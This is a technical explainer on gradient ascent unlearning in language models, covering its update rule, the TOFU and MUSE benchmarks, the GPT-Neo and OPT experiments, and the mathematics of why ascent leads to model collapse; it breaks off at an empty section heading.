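# Gradient ascent unlearning and why it makes language models collapse

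## What gradient ascent unlearning is and where it came from

Gradient ascent unlearning is a method for making a trained language model forget chosen text. Developers continue training the model on that text with the sign of the update reversed, so each step makes the text less probable under the model. They need such methods because language models memorize parts of their training data and can reproduce them, including private details and copyrighted passages. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, cites Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets individuals demand the erasure of their personal data. Gradient ascent (GA) is about the simplest method to try. A few steps can suppress a memorized passage, but a long run often ruins the model.

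### The training step and its reversal

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

```
p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)
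```

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one, so one token can only become less likely if others become more likely.

The training loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL): minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives an NLL of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Ordinary training lowers the average NLL by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which a small change to the weights θ raises the loss L fastest, and a descent step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

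```
θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)
```

The learning rate η sets the step size. The derivative of the NLL with respect to a logit is p(v) − 1 for the actual next token and p(v) for every other token. Descent therefore raises the actual token's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability.

GA changes one character:

```
θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ)
```

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) give the rule in this form in *Large Language Model Unlearning* and call η the "(un)learning rate". Gradient ascent reverses the changes that gradient descent would make to the logits. It lowers the logit of the target token, the actual next token in a text the model should forget, and raises the logit of every other token in proportion to the probability that token already had.

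Training software minimizes by default, so in practice developers leave the optimizer alone and negate the loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to minimize as an average log-probability:

```
L_GA(θ) = E[ log p_θ(y | x) ],   with (x, y) from the forget set
```

The forget set is the collection of examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, x is a prompt or preceding text, and y is what follows it. Papers differ on the bookkeeping. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, sum the NLL over every token of a passage, while Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, average it over the tokens of an answer and leave the question out of the loss. The loop is the same in both cases:

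```
input: trained weights θ, forget set F, learning rate η
repeat
    B ← next batch of examples from F
    L ← average NLL of the model on B
    L ← −L                          # the sign change
    g ← gradient of L with respect to θ
    θ ← optimizer_step(θ, g, η)
until the stopping test passes
return θ
```

The objective has no minimum, so the decision to stop training has to be based on something other than the loss. Jang and colleagues stopped once two memorization scores on the forget set fell to the average for text outside the training data. Maini and colleagues stopped after five passes over the forget set.

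### The retrained model as the goal

Unlearned models are usually compared with a retrained model, which a developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set, the examples that remain after the forget set is removed. Ren and colleagues formally define the goal as finding the output distribution closest to the retrained model's, by some measure of divergence, among those a method can reach.

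A model that matches the retrained one may still get some examples in the forget set right. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) retrained an image classifier without 100 photographs of one celebrity. The new network still labelled about 85% of them correctly, presumably because it had other pictures of the same person to learn from. A network that got all 100 wrong would be easy to tell apart from one that had never trained on them.

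Yao and colleagues instead want the model's output on a harmful or copyright-seeking prompt to move as far as possible from the unwanted text, and they accept unreadable strings as a result. Gibberish on the forget set is a success by their standard but a failure if the aim is to match the retrained model, so whether GA "worked" in a given paper depends on which goal is used.

Retraining gives the right answer by definition, but it is impractical to do on request because each deletion would mean repeating the whole training run. Requests may also come too far apart to be handled together. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two GDPR requests that arrive 31 days apart, each with a 30-day deadline. Jang and colleagues estimated that GA took about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, one GA step on a 7-billion-parameter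 model took 4.14 seconds on eight graphics processors and covered 65,536 tokens. At that rate, a pass over 800,000 tokens of news takes less than a minute.

Why should such a cheap procedure come anywhere near the expensive one? The intuition is that training moved the weights down the loss on the forget set, so moving them back up should approximately "revert" that part of the optimization, as Zhang and colleagues put it. An identity that Golatkar and colleagues use for another purpose gives the idea some footing. Write the total training loss as a forget part plus a retain part. At a minimum of the total, its gradient is zero, so the gradients of the two parts must cancel:

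```
∇L_retain(θ) = −∇L_forget(θ)
```

At that minimum, a step of ascent on the forget set is exactly a step of descent on the retain set, and the developer can take it without access to the retained data. The two steps stop being equal once the weights move off the minimum, and large language models rarely finish training at one. Ascent also does not retrace the path of training, because it uses gradients at the final weights, whereas each original step used the gradient at the weights the model had at the time.

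### From image classifiers to language models

Golatkar and colleagues tried the method on image classifiers under the name Negative Gradient, which later papers shorten to NegGrad. It was one of four baselines for their own technique of adding noise to the weights. When the task was to forget a whole class of images, it matched the retrained network, with 100% error on the forgotten class and none on the retained training images. When the task was to forget 100 images from a class, its error on them stayed at zero, while retrained networks got 15% to 19% wrong. The treated networks also relearned the forgotten images quickly, a sign that most of the information was still in the weights. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, credit this work with introducing the method and name two later variants, NegGrad+ and Advanced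 NegGrad, which add training on the retain set. A similar method already existed for text generation. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) lowered the likelihood of malicious or overused replies that a dialogue model had produced, and had to mix in the ordinary training loss to preserve the model's performance. Its purpose was to correct behaviour, not to remove training data. Jang and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to unlearn specific token sequences in language models, and they reported little damage to the larger ones. Uses widened from 2023, when Yao and colleagues applied ascent, with extra loss terms, to harmful responses, copyrighted text and factual errors. They argued that large models have enough capacity to tolerate ascent, which would be too disruptive in a small classifier.

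### TOFU and MUSE

As researchers developed more unlearning methods, they also developed more ways to test them. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes the resulting research as fragmented, and in response provides a shared codebase and compares eight methods on ten metrics. Much of the evidence on GA comes from two benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, makes the comparison with a retrained model practical. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, based on attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. They then fine-tuned an existing model, either Llama-2-7B or the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. Because the invented authors appear nowhere else, a copy of the base model fine-tuned only on the retain set can serve as the retrained model, without repeating pretraining. The forget set covers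 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. However, TOFU tests only the removal of facts learned in a short fine-tuning run, not of anything learned in pretraining.

TOFU's measure of forgetting starts from a truth ratio for each question in the forget set:

```
              average over five wrong answers of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)
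truth ratio = ------------------------------------------------------------------------
                     P(paraphrased right answer | question)^(1/length)
```

The exponent corrects for the answer's length in tokens. A low ratio means the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones, and the paraphrase helps detect a model that has lost the exact wording but kept the fact. Maini and colleagues use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the distributions of these ratios for the unlearned model and the stand-in. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves, and its p-value is the forget quality. A high value means the test finds no significant difference between the two models. For a Llama-2-7B model before any unlearning, forget quality on the 10% split is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

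A given forget quality is easier to reach on a smaller split, because the same gap between the curves gives a lower p-value in a larger sample. By the test's formula, the curves must differ by about 0.30 to push the p-value below 0.05 on the 40 questions of the 1% split, but by only about 0.10 on the 400 questions of the 10% split. A more serious weakness, which Maini and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model producing random words may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities and so earn a high forget quality.

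They guard against this by reporting model utility next to it. Utility combines the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer (measured by ROUGE), and a rescaled truth ratio. The benchmark computes these three measures on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on questions about general world facts, then takes the harmonic mean of the nine numbers. One very low number lowers a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. If eight of the numbers are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

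MUSE uses real and longer text. Lee and colleagues built one corpus from BBC news articles published after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain. TOFU has about 0.15 million tokens in total. Their other corpus uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and articles from a fan wiki about the series as the retain set, so a method must remove the books while keeping closely related knowledge. For each corpus, they chose a 7-billion-parameter base model whose pretraining data did not include the text. They fine-tuned it with the forget set to get the original model, and without the forget set to get the retrained one.

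Two of the MUSE scores measure memorization. Evaluators test verbatim memorization by giving the model the opening of a forget-set passage and measuring how much its continuation overlaps with the real text. They test knowledge memorization by asking questions about the content and scoring the answers in the same way. On the news corpus, the original model scores 58.4 on verbatim memorization and 63.9 on knowledge memorization, while the retrained model scores 20.8 and 33.1. A model can evidently produce a fair amount of correct text about news it never trained on, so a method that drives both scores to zero has lowered them too far.

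The privacy score checks whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was once training data:

```
PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained
```

AUC measures how well an attack based on the model's loss separates forget-set text from comparable held-out text, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. PrivLeak should be near zero. A large negative value means the loss on the forget set is still unusually low, while a large positive value means unlearning has made it abnormally high, which also reveals the deletion.

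MUSE measures utility by applying the question-answering score to the retain set, where the original news model scores 55.2 and the retrained one scores 55.0. It repeats this measurement as the news forget set grows to 3.3 million tokens, and again over four successive deletion requests. Lee and colleagues stop a GA run after the first pass over the forget set that leaves the model's utility below the retrained model's, or after ten passes if that never happens.

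## What a few steps of ascent achieved in early experiments

In the first experiments on language models, in 2022, Jang and colleagues applied ten or twenty steps of gradient ascent to models that could recite parts of their training data. The largest model stopped reciting the passages and scored almost as well as before on standard benchmarks. A year later Yao and colleagues reported similar success on harmful and copyrighted text, but they had added other loss terms because ascent alone had ruined a model.

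### Forgetting 32 passages

Jang and colleagues used open GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. They drew passages from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, a set of 15,000 Pile excerpts, each 200 tokens long, that are fairly easy to extract from a model. In the main experiment they unlearned 32 random passages at once and averaged the results over five random draws. Each batch held all 32 passages, so one pass over the forget set was a single weight update. They fixed the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ because higher rates did more damage and lower ones made forgetting too slow.

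They used two scores to decide when a passage was gone. Memorization accuracy (MA) is the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is the actual next token:

```
MA(x) = Σ_t 1[ argmax_v p_θ(v | x_<t) = x_t ] / (T − 1)
```

Here T is the length of the passage, x_<t is everything before position t, and 1[·] equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Extraction likelihood (EL), which the paper introduced, imitates an attacker who knows the start of a passage and asks the model to continue:

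```
EL_n(x) = Σ_t OVERLAP_n( f_θ(x_<t), x_≥t ) / (T − n),   t = 1, …, T − n

OVERLAP_n(a, b) = share of the n-token runs in a that also occur in b
```

The function f_θ(x_<t) is the model's continuation, generated by always taking the most likely token. With n set to 10, a continuation scores above zero only if it reproduces at least ten consecutive tokens of the real text. The score is averaged over 190 starting points to cover attackers who know almost none of the passage as well as those who know nearly all of it.

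A passage counted as forgotten once both scores fell to or below their averages on 10,000 Pile passages that the model had never trained on. For the 2.7B model, those averages were 5.5% for EL and 34.0% for MA. A model predicts about a third of the tokens in unfamiliar text correctly because much of language is predictable. In practice, a run stopped when the average scores of the 32 passages met these thresholds, so an individual passage could still be above them.

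The table shows average scores before and after unlearning. The benchmark column is the average accuracy on nine tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions on common sense and science. The dialogue column is the average F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference reply, over four conversation datasets.

| Model | EL (%) | MA (%) | Benchmarks (%) | Dialogue F1 | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
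| 125M | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3B | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7B | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

The larger models had memorized more, forgot in fewer updates and lost less performance, so the authors called them "strong unlearners". Mixing random noise into the model's output probabilities, without changing its weights, also stopped extraction, but it cut the 2.7B model's dialogue score to 6.9.

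Much of the forgetting came before any measurable harm. A second set of runs ended earlier, once the passages were harder to extract from GPT-Neo than from OPT, a comparable model family trained on data with duplicate documents removed. The 2.7B model reached that point in 5.4 updates. Its EL was then 13.0%, its benchmark accuracy was unchanged and its dialogue score had risen to 12.5. The 125M model needed 11 updates and still had a dialogue score of 8.0, which fell to 2.6 over the next six or so updates.

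### Generation suffered first

The 1.3B model lost about a quarter of its dialogue score even though its benchmark average barely moved, which shows why the choice of test matters. In one of the five runs, the benchmark average rose to 50.5% while the dialogue score fell from 11.5 to 6.5. The run with the worst benchmark average, 47.6%, had the best dialogue score, 10.8. In a multiple-choice task, the model only has to rank a few given answers correctly. When it generates text, each token becomes part of the context for the next, so an early mistake can disrupt everything after it.

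Perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL, also showed damage that was not visible in the benchmark scores. On ordinary Pile text that Jang and colleagues had not tried to remove, it rose from 10.4 to 17.9 for the 2.7B model and from 17.8 to 578 for the 125M model. They suggested, but did not test, that ascent spreads probability more evenly over the vocabulary while mostly leaving the top token in place, and they left perplexity out of their main evaluation for this reason. A model retrained without 32 short passages out of 825 gigabytes would have almost exactly the same perplexity as the original, so by that standard the increase is a side effect that needs explaining.

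The sample outputs are consistent with this. Before unlearning, the 1.3B model could complete a publisher's contact page word for word from its first 100 tokens. Afterwards it reproduced about 3% of the remainder, then produced disconnected phrases about "levels". Given the start of an illustrator's blog, an unlearned model wrote that it had been working on a project "for a while now" and repeated the sentence with small variations until it reached the length limit. Both count as successes under the paper's definition because the attack failed, but neither is a plausible continuation from a model that had never been trained on the page.

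The paper also reported that unlearning sometimes improved a model. The best results from many runs were on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where one run raised the 1.3B model's accuracy from 57.4% to 67.5%. The 125M model started at 37.6%, and its accuracy after unlearning ranged from 2.6% to 45.6% across five draws of 32 passages. With the same settings, the procedure could improve accuracy a little or nearly eliminate it, depending on which passages were in the forget set.

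### How many passages, and which ones

Forgetting 128 passages at once did heavy damage on average at every model size, but the damage varied widely between runs. Three of the five runs on the 2.7B model ended with benchmark averages between 48.4% and 50.2%, not far below the original 52.3%, while the other two fell to 38.7% and 34.8%. In the worst run, LAMBADA accuracy dropped from 62.2% to 0.4%.

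The authors then split the same 128 passages into four chunks of 32 and unlearned them one after another, moving on when each chunk met the forgetting rule. This time accuracy on the nine benchmarks hardly changed, though they did not report dialogue scores. Earlier chunks stayed forgotten, and later ones took only one or two updates each. The authors suspected that the passages resembled one another, so unlearning the first chunk partly unlearned the rest. If so, the result may depend on this collection, which contains a lot of near-standard material such as software licences.

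To test how much the content mattered, the researchers ran ten updates on the 1.3B model, using eight passages at a time from a single source. Benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points for emails from the Enron corpus, 1.1 for computer code, 2.8 for biomedical papers and 4.5 for patent text. They interpreted this to mean that structured text, such as address lists, is safer to remove than ordinary prose, presumably because prose has more in common with the model's other tasks. That is plausible, but the patent average includes one unusually bad draw out of five, in which accuracy ended at 38.8%. Without it, the average loss would be about 2.9 points, close to that for biomedical papers. Court opinions were harder to unlearn. Their EL was still 12.1% after ten updates, while it was zero for most other sources.

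### How far the GPT-Neo result carries

In *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models*, Lee, Rim and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same learning rate and passages from the same challenge, and extended it to OPT. They got much the same result on the 2.7B GPT-Neo model, where benchmark accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.9% and the dialogue score did not change. Their test was somewhat easier, because computing the forgetting thresholds on a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts made them looser.

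The 2.7B OPT model had collapsed after the same average number of passes, 6.2, with its benchmark accuracy falling from 53.8% to 37.0% and its dialogue score from 13.7 to 1.2. Unlearning in successive chunks did not help either, as both measures reached their lowest values after the second chunk of 32. In one run on the 1.3B OPT model, the dialogue score averaged 13.1 at the fourth pass, when EL met its threshold, but had fallen to 2.3 by the next pass, when MA met its own threshold.

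Lee, Rim and colleagues believe that training data explains why two model families of the same size differed so much, though they did not isolate the cause. GPT-Neo saw many duplicates of the Pile's documents, which may have helped it keep its general ability during unlearning, whereas OPT trained on deduplicated text and on other sources as well. Whatever the cause, the mild result of 2022 was partly due to the use of GPT-Neo.

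They also found a gap in the forgetting rule. EL and MA both look only at the model's top choice, so a token counts as forgotten as soon as it slips into second place. If its probability is still 0.45, a model that samples its output at random, as chatbots usually do, will produce it nearly half the time. Their replacement, remnant memorization accuracy, averages the probability of the correct token:

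```
RMA(x) = Σ_t p_θ(x_t | x_<t) / (T − 1)
```

They unlearned GPT-Neo with their own method and sampled from the resulting models. Those that met the RMA threshold reproduced less of the original text than those that met only the EL or the MA threshold.

Ascent also often overshot. The 2.7B model's final EL was 1.6%, well below its 5.5% on unseen text. In one run with a single passage, MA ended at 3.0%, against 34.0% for unseen text. A model retrained without that passage would not be expected to predict it so much worse than other unseen text. Jang and colleagues set only an upper limit on the two scores and never compared their models with retrained ones. Their results therefore show that ascent can block a simple extraction attack with little downside, but not whether the resulting model resembles one that never saw the data.

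Later papers differ in how much of this they report. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) still summarises the effect on performance as minimal or negligible. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) more accurately describes ascent as often effective on small datasets over a few epochs but prone to catastrophic collapse when prolonged. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025), Tan, Qu and colleagues used plain ascent to remove five of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B, and the model's accuracy on general knowledge fell by 0.51, to 0.32.

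### Harmful answers, copyrighted text and false claims

Yao and colleagues instead wanted to correct a model's behaviour when a developer has examples of bad output but none of good output. They gave two reasons for using ascent, besides large models' ability to tolerate it. Ascent needs only the bad examples, and lowers their probability directly rather than by making better answers more likely. It also takes no more compute than ordinary fine-tuning.

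Their own trial of ascent alone, run on the 1.3B OPT model with harmful question-answer pairs, put the claim about capacity in doubt. After about 200 batches, the loss on those pairs had passed 60, which is extremely high, but the model was still giving harmful answers. The loss measures only how unlikely the recorded answer is, so a model can make that answer practically impossible and still produce another one just as bad. The harmful answers stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when the model was printing blank space or nonsense. By then it was also failing on harmless questions. When asked which language all Europeans speak, it printed the label "Answer" over and over.

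They therefore combined ascent with two other terms:

```
θ ← θ − ε₁ ∇L_forget − ε₂ ∇L_random − ε₃ ∇L_normal
```

L_forget is the gradient ascent loss on the unwanted answer. L_random is the ordinary NLL of unrelated replies to the same harmful prompts, which trains the model to answer off-topic but in grammatical sentences. L_normal keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to its original ones, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The authors found that this preserved normal behaviour better than ordinary training on the same prompts.

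Their second argument for the random replies was that these could raise the loss even when ascent alone barely changed it. To a first approximation, an ascent step with learning rate η raises the loss by η‖∇L‖², which is close to zero when the gradient is small, as it is for text the model already predicts with confidence. Adding the random reply changes the loss by a further −η ∇L · ∇L_random. This term shrinks in proportion to the gradient rather than its square, but it raises the loss only if the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions. The authors hoped that some randomly chosen replies would meet this condition.

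They tested the method on three tasks, with two OPT models and Llama-2-7B. For the copyright task, they first fine-tuned each model on the first Harry Potter novel to be sure it had the text to forget. The rows they label "GA" include the KL term, so they don't show results for gradient ascent alone. The figures below are for Llama-2-7B on the prompts used in unlearning. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the output.

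| Task | Original | Ascent + KL | Ascent + KL + random replies | Diversity, original → ascent + KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 54% | 2% | 1% | 0.355 → 0.953 |
| Copyright leaks | 81% | 0% | 1% | 0.667 → 0.007 |
| False answers | 49.5% | 13% | 11.5% | 0.435 → 0.035 |

The effect carried over to similar prompts that the authors had held back. Harmful answers to new questions fell from 51.5% to 1%, and leaks from parts of the novel outside the forget set fell from 81% to 0%. But the outputs were rarely usable. A diversity of 0.007 means the model was repeating essentially one character. Diversity was high on the harmful prompts, but the authors describe most of those outputs as blank space or nonsensical strings. They accepted this because, in their view, a developer with no examples of good answers cannot expect better outputs.

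Blank replies complicate the comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model towards answers that people prefer, because a blank reply cannot be harmful. On the 1.3B OPT model, ascent with the KL term cut harmful answers to unseen prompts to 3%, against 7.5% for RLHF, in about 2% of the computing time. But the diversity of its output on the prompts used in unlearning was only 0.118, against 0.868 for RLHF. Replacing the random replies with a fixed refusal raised that diversity to 0.864 and kept the harmful rate on unseen prompts at 3%.

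A separate model that rates answer quality gave the unlearned models' answers to harmless prompts scores broadly similar to the originals', although Llama-2-7B's score fell from −3.3 to −4.3 in the harmfulness task. For two of the three tasks, the harmless questions came from TruthfulQA, which also supplied the prompts for L_normal, so the test used the kind of question on which training had kept the model close to the original. Yao and colleagues warn that when harmful and harmless prompts differ in format, a model can learn to respond to the format alone without forgetting the content. In the false-answers task, the questions to unlearn were deliberately misleading and the harmless ones were straightforward, and Yao and colleagues note that the model only had to tell the two kinds apart.

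## Why the objective never tells the model to stop

In Yao and colleagues' trial of ascent alone, the loss on the harmful answers passed 60, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁶ per token. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. Jang and colleagues' models also ended up worse at predicting the forgotten passages than text they had never seen, even though a stopping rule ended each run early. Both results follow from the derivative of the loss, which makes ascent push weakly on a token the model predicts with confidence and at almost full strength on one that has already become unlikely.

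### The push on each logit

Let y be the target token and p its current probability. At one position in the text, the loss in terms of the logits is

```
L = −log p = log Σ_u exp(z_u) − z_y
```

Differentiating the first term with respect to z_v gives the softmax probability p(v), and the second contributes −1 for the target token alone. Suppose for now that the optimizer can adjust the logits directly. One step of gradient ascent then makes these changes:

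```
z_y ← z_y − η (1 − p)
z_v ← z_v + η p(v)
```

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses the same derivative to explain why ascent is unstable. The probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − p, so their logits rise by η(1 − p) in total, exactly as much as the target's logit falls.

Gradient descent makes the same changes with the signs reversed, and the factor 1 − p weakens the push as training succeeds and p approaches 1. When p is 99%, the push is 1% of its maximum, so descent on a well-learned token nearly stops by itself. Ascent lowers p towards 0, so the push grows towards its maximum as ascent succeeds. It reaches 50% of the maximum when p is 50%, 90% when p is 10%, and 99.9% when p is 0.1%.

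Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. If a retrained model would give the token a probability of 10%, ascent is still pushing at 90% of its maximum strength when the token reaches that level. It pushes at almost full strength when the probability has fallen to that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Cha and colleagues add that different passages need different numbers of updates, yet ascent keeps pushing on all of them, including those the model has already forgotten.

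### A worked example with two tokens

We can see how uneven the process is with a vocabulary of two tokens. Let d be the target's logit minus the other token's logit, so the target's probability is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Each step lowers the target's logit by η(1 − p) and raises the other by the same amount. With η = 0.5, d decreases by 1 − p per step.

Treating the number of steps t as continuous gives a formula for how long a given fall takes:

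```
d′(t) = −(1 − p) = −1 / (1 + exp(d))

t = (d₀ + exp(d₀)) − (d₁ + exp(d₁))
```

Here d₀ is the gap at the start and d₁ the gap at the end. A probability of 99% means a gap of ln 99 = 4.595, a probability of 50% means a gap of 0, and a probability of 1% means a gap of −4.595. Therefore:

```
99% → 50%:   (4.595 + 99) − (0 + 1)          = 102.6 steps
50% → 1%:    (0 + 1) − (−4.595 + 0.010)      =   5.6 steps
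```

Taking the steps one at a time gives 105 and 6, because the push then stays fixed within each step instead of growing continuously. Most of the slow phase comes at the very beginning:

| Fall in probability | Steps | Push at the end, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 99% → 90% | 92.4 | 10% |
| 90% → 50% | 10.2 | 50% |
| 50% → 10% | 3.1 | 90% |
| 10% → 1% | 2.5 | 99% |
| 1% → 0.1% | 2.3 | 99.9% |

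The term exp(d₀) equals p / (1 − p), the odds in favour of the target token, so the number of steps needed to make a memorized token unlikely is roughly proportional to those odds. Starting from a probability of 99.9% instead of 99% would add about 900 steps. Once the token's probability is low, the exponential term is negligible, so each further tenfold drop takes about 2.3 (ln 10) steps, and the loss rises by almost 1 per step for as long as the run lasts.

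Descent follows the same curve in the other direction. It needs fewer than 6 steps to go from 1% to 50%, about 103 more to reach 99%, and another 900 to reach 99.9%. Each additional nine takes about ten times as many steps as the one before, whereas ascent needs the same number of steps for every tenfold drop in probability.

The example also shows how few steps can separate stopping too early from stopping too late. Suppose again that a retrained model would give the token a probability of 10%. The probability is still 86% ten steps before ascent reaches that level, and about 0.0006% ten steps after.

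In a real vocabulary, the target's log-odds fall by between η(1 − p) and 2η(1 − p) per small step. The higher rate applies when one other token holds all the remaining probability, as in the example, and the lower rate when thousands of tokens share it evenly. The same fall can therefore take up to twice as many steps as in the example, but the curve keeps the same shape.

The effect on the loss is even more uneven because it depends on the square of the push, as in Yao and colleagues' argument for random replies. In the example, each step raises the loss by about 0.0001 when the token's probability is 99% and by nearly 1, about 10,000 times as much, once the token has become very unlikely.

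Other unlearning losses can have the same slow start. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) compares two ways of pulling a memorized prediction towards a fixed target distribution. One has a gradient equal to the gap between the current and target probabilities, so the gradient is large from the beginning. The other weights its gradient by the model's current probabilities, so the gradient becomes small when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token.

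### How AdamW shortens the slow phase

Developers rarely train language models with the plain update used in the example. The usual optimizer is AdamW, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. Leaving aside weight decay, its update is

```
θ ← θ − η m / (√v + ε)
```

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by 100 multiplies m and √v by 100 as well, so the step hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues rely on this property, which they call scale invariance, when they vary the weights of their loss terms. The same property lets AdamW turn a small but steady gradient into a step of normal size. If AdamW adjusts the two logits in the example directly, with the same η and its usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999, the probability falls below 50% on the 6th step and below 1% on the 11th. The slow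 phase shrinks from 105 steps to 6.

A real model gets only part of that speed-up, because the optimizer rescales each weight's gradient after combining all the tokens in a batch. If a batch mixes memorized tokens with poorly learned ones, the poorly learned tokens supply nearly all of the gradient and so largely determine how AdamW scales it. The memorized tokens' own gradients then still contribute relatively little to the update. The speed-up is largest when the model has memorized the whole batch about equally well.

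AdamW keeps rescaling the gradient after the model has unlearned the token. If the gradient shrinks late in the run, the steps do not shrink in proportion, so the optimizer does not stop the updates either.

### Loss, logits and weights

Papers on unlearning often describe ascent as "unbounded" without specifying what has no bound. The answer differs for the loss, its gradient at the logits and its gradient at the weights:

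| Quantity | Target token memorized (p near 1) | Target token suppressed (p near 0) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | near 0 | keeps rising | none |
| Length of the gradient at the logits | near 0 | between 1 and √2 | √2 |
| Length of the gradient at the weights | usually small | depends on the network | none in general |

The loss has no upper limit because −log p grows without end as p approaches zero. It is also convex in the logits, curving upwards like a bowl, so ascent never reaches a peak where it could settle. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves plain ascent out of its comparison of fourteen unlearning methods because the objective, the negated loss, has no lower bound and no stationary point. That is correct for the logits of a single token. In a network's weights, however, the gradients from different tokens can cancel, and a minimum of the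 forget-set loss is a stationary point. That point is unstable because ascent moves away from it after any small disturbance.

A function without an upper limit can still have a small slope. The functions x², x and log x all grow without end, but their slopes grow, stay constant and shrink to zero respectively. For a suppressed token, the NLL behaves like x: it rises almost in a straight line as the target's logit falls. The squared length of its gradient at the logits is

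```
‖∇_z L‖² = (1 − p)² + Σ_{v≠y} p(v)²
```

The sum on the right cannot exceed (1 − p)², so the length is always between 1 − p and √2(1 − p). During ascent, the gradient with respect to the logits therefore stays bounded and never reaches zero.

A different way of writing the gradient can hide this limit. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, express it in terms of the probability instead of its logarithm:

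```
∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p
```

They call 1/p the "inverse confidence" term and hold it mainly responsible for excessive unlearning, because it grows very large as the token becomes unlikely, reaching 1,000 at p = 0.001. But ∇p shrinks at the same time. The derivative of p with respect to the target's logit is p(1 − p), so multiplying by 1/p leaves 1 − p, which approaches 1 as the token becomes unlikely. The inverse-confidence term therefore keeps the push on the logit from fading but doesn't make it explode. If developers minimized the probability itself, the push would be p(1 − p), which fades once the token is unlikely.

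The weights are where real growth is possible. By the chain rule,

```
∇_θ L = Jᵀ ∇_z L
```

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how each logit responds to each weight. Yin and colleagues use this to bound the gradient at the weights by √2 times the size of J. A Jacobian is not a constant in a deep network. It depends on the current weights and activations, and it can grow or shrink as they change. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, list "arbitrarily large gradients" among the faults of ascent. The statement is false at the logits, and it can be true at the weights only if the Jacobian grows.

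Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that the gradient's length can both grow and shrink during ascent. They ran ascent on Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps on the 5% TOFU split and tracked the dot product between the gradients of the unlearning objective and the NLL. On the forget set these gradients are exact opposites, so their dot product is minus the squared length of either one. It fell from about zero to −350,000, which implies a gradient length of about 590, and was relatively close to zero again in the later steps.

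Wang and colleagues attribute the later fall in the gradient at the weights to the objective reaching "its empirical convergence stage". But the gradient at the logits is still large for suppressed tokens, because 1 − p is close to its maximum of 1. The Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights must therefore have shrunk, or the gradients from different tokens must have cancelled. Normalization layers could have shrunk the Jacobian, since their derivative gets smaller as their input grows, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

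The output layer was an exception. Its effect stayed large to the end, which is consistent with the algebra. For a single token, the gradient of the output matrix is the product of the logit gradient and the final hidden state, so its length is at least 1 − p times the length of that state. In Llama models, normalization just before the output layer keeps the hidden state from shrinking toward zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the output layer continues to lower the objective simply by scaling its weights.

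### Do the weights and the gradients both grow?

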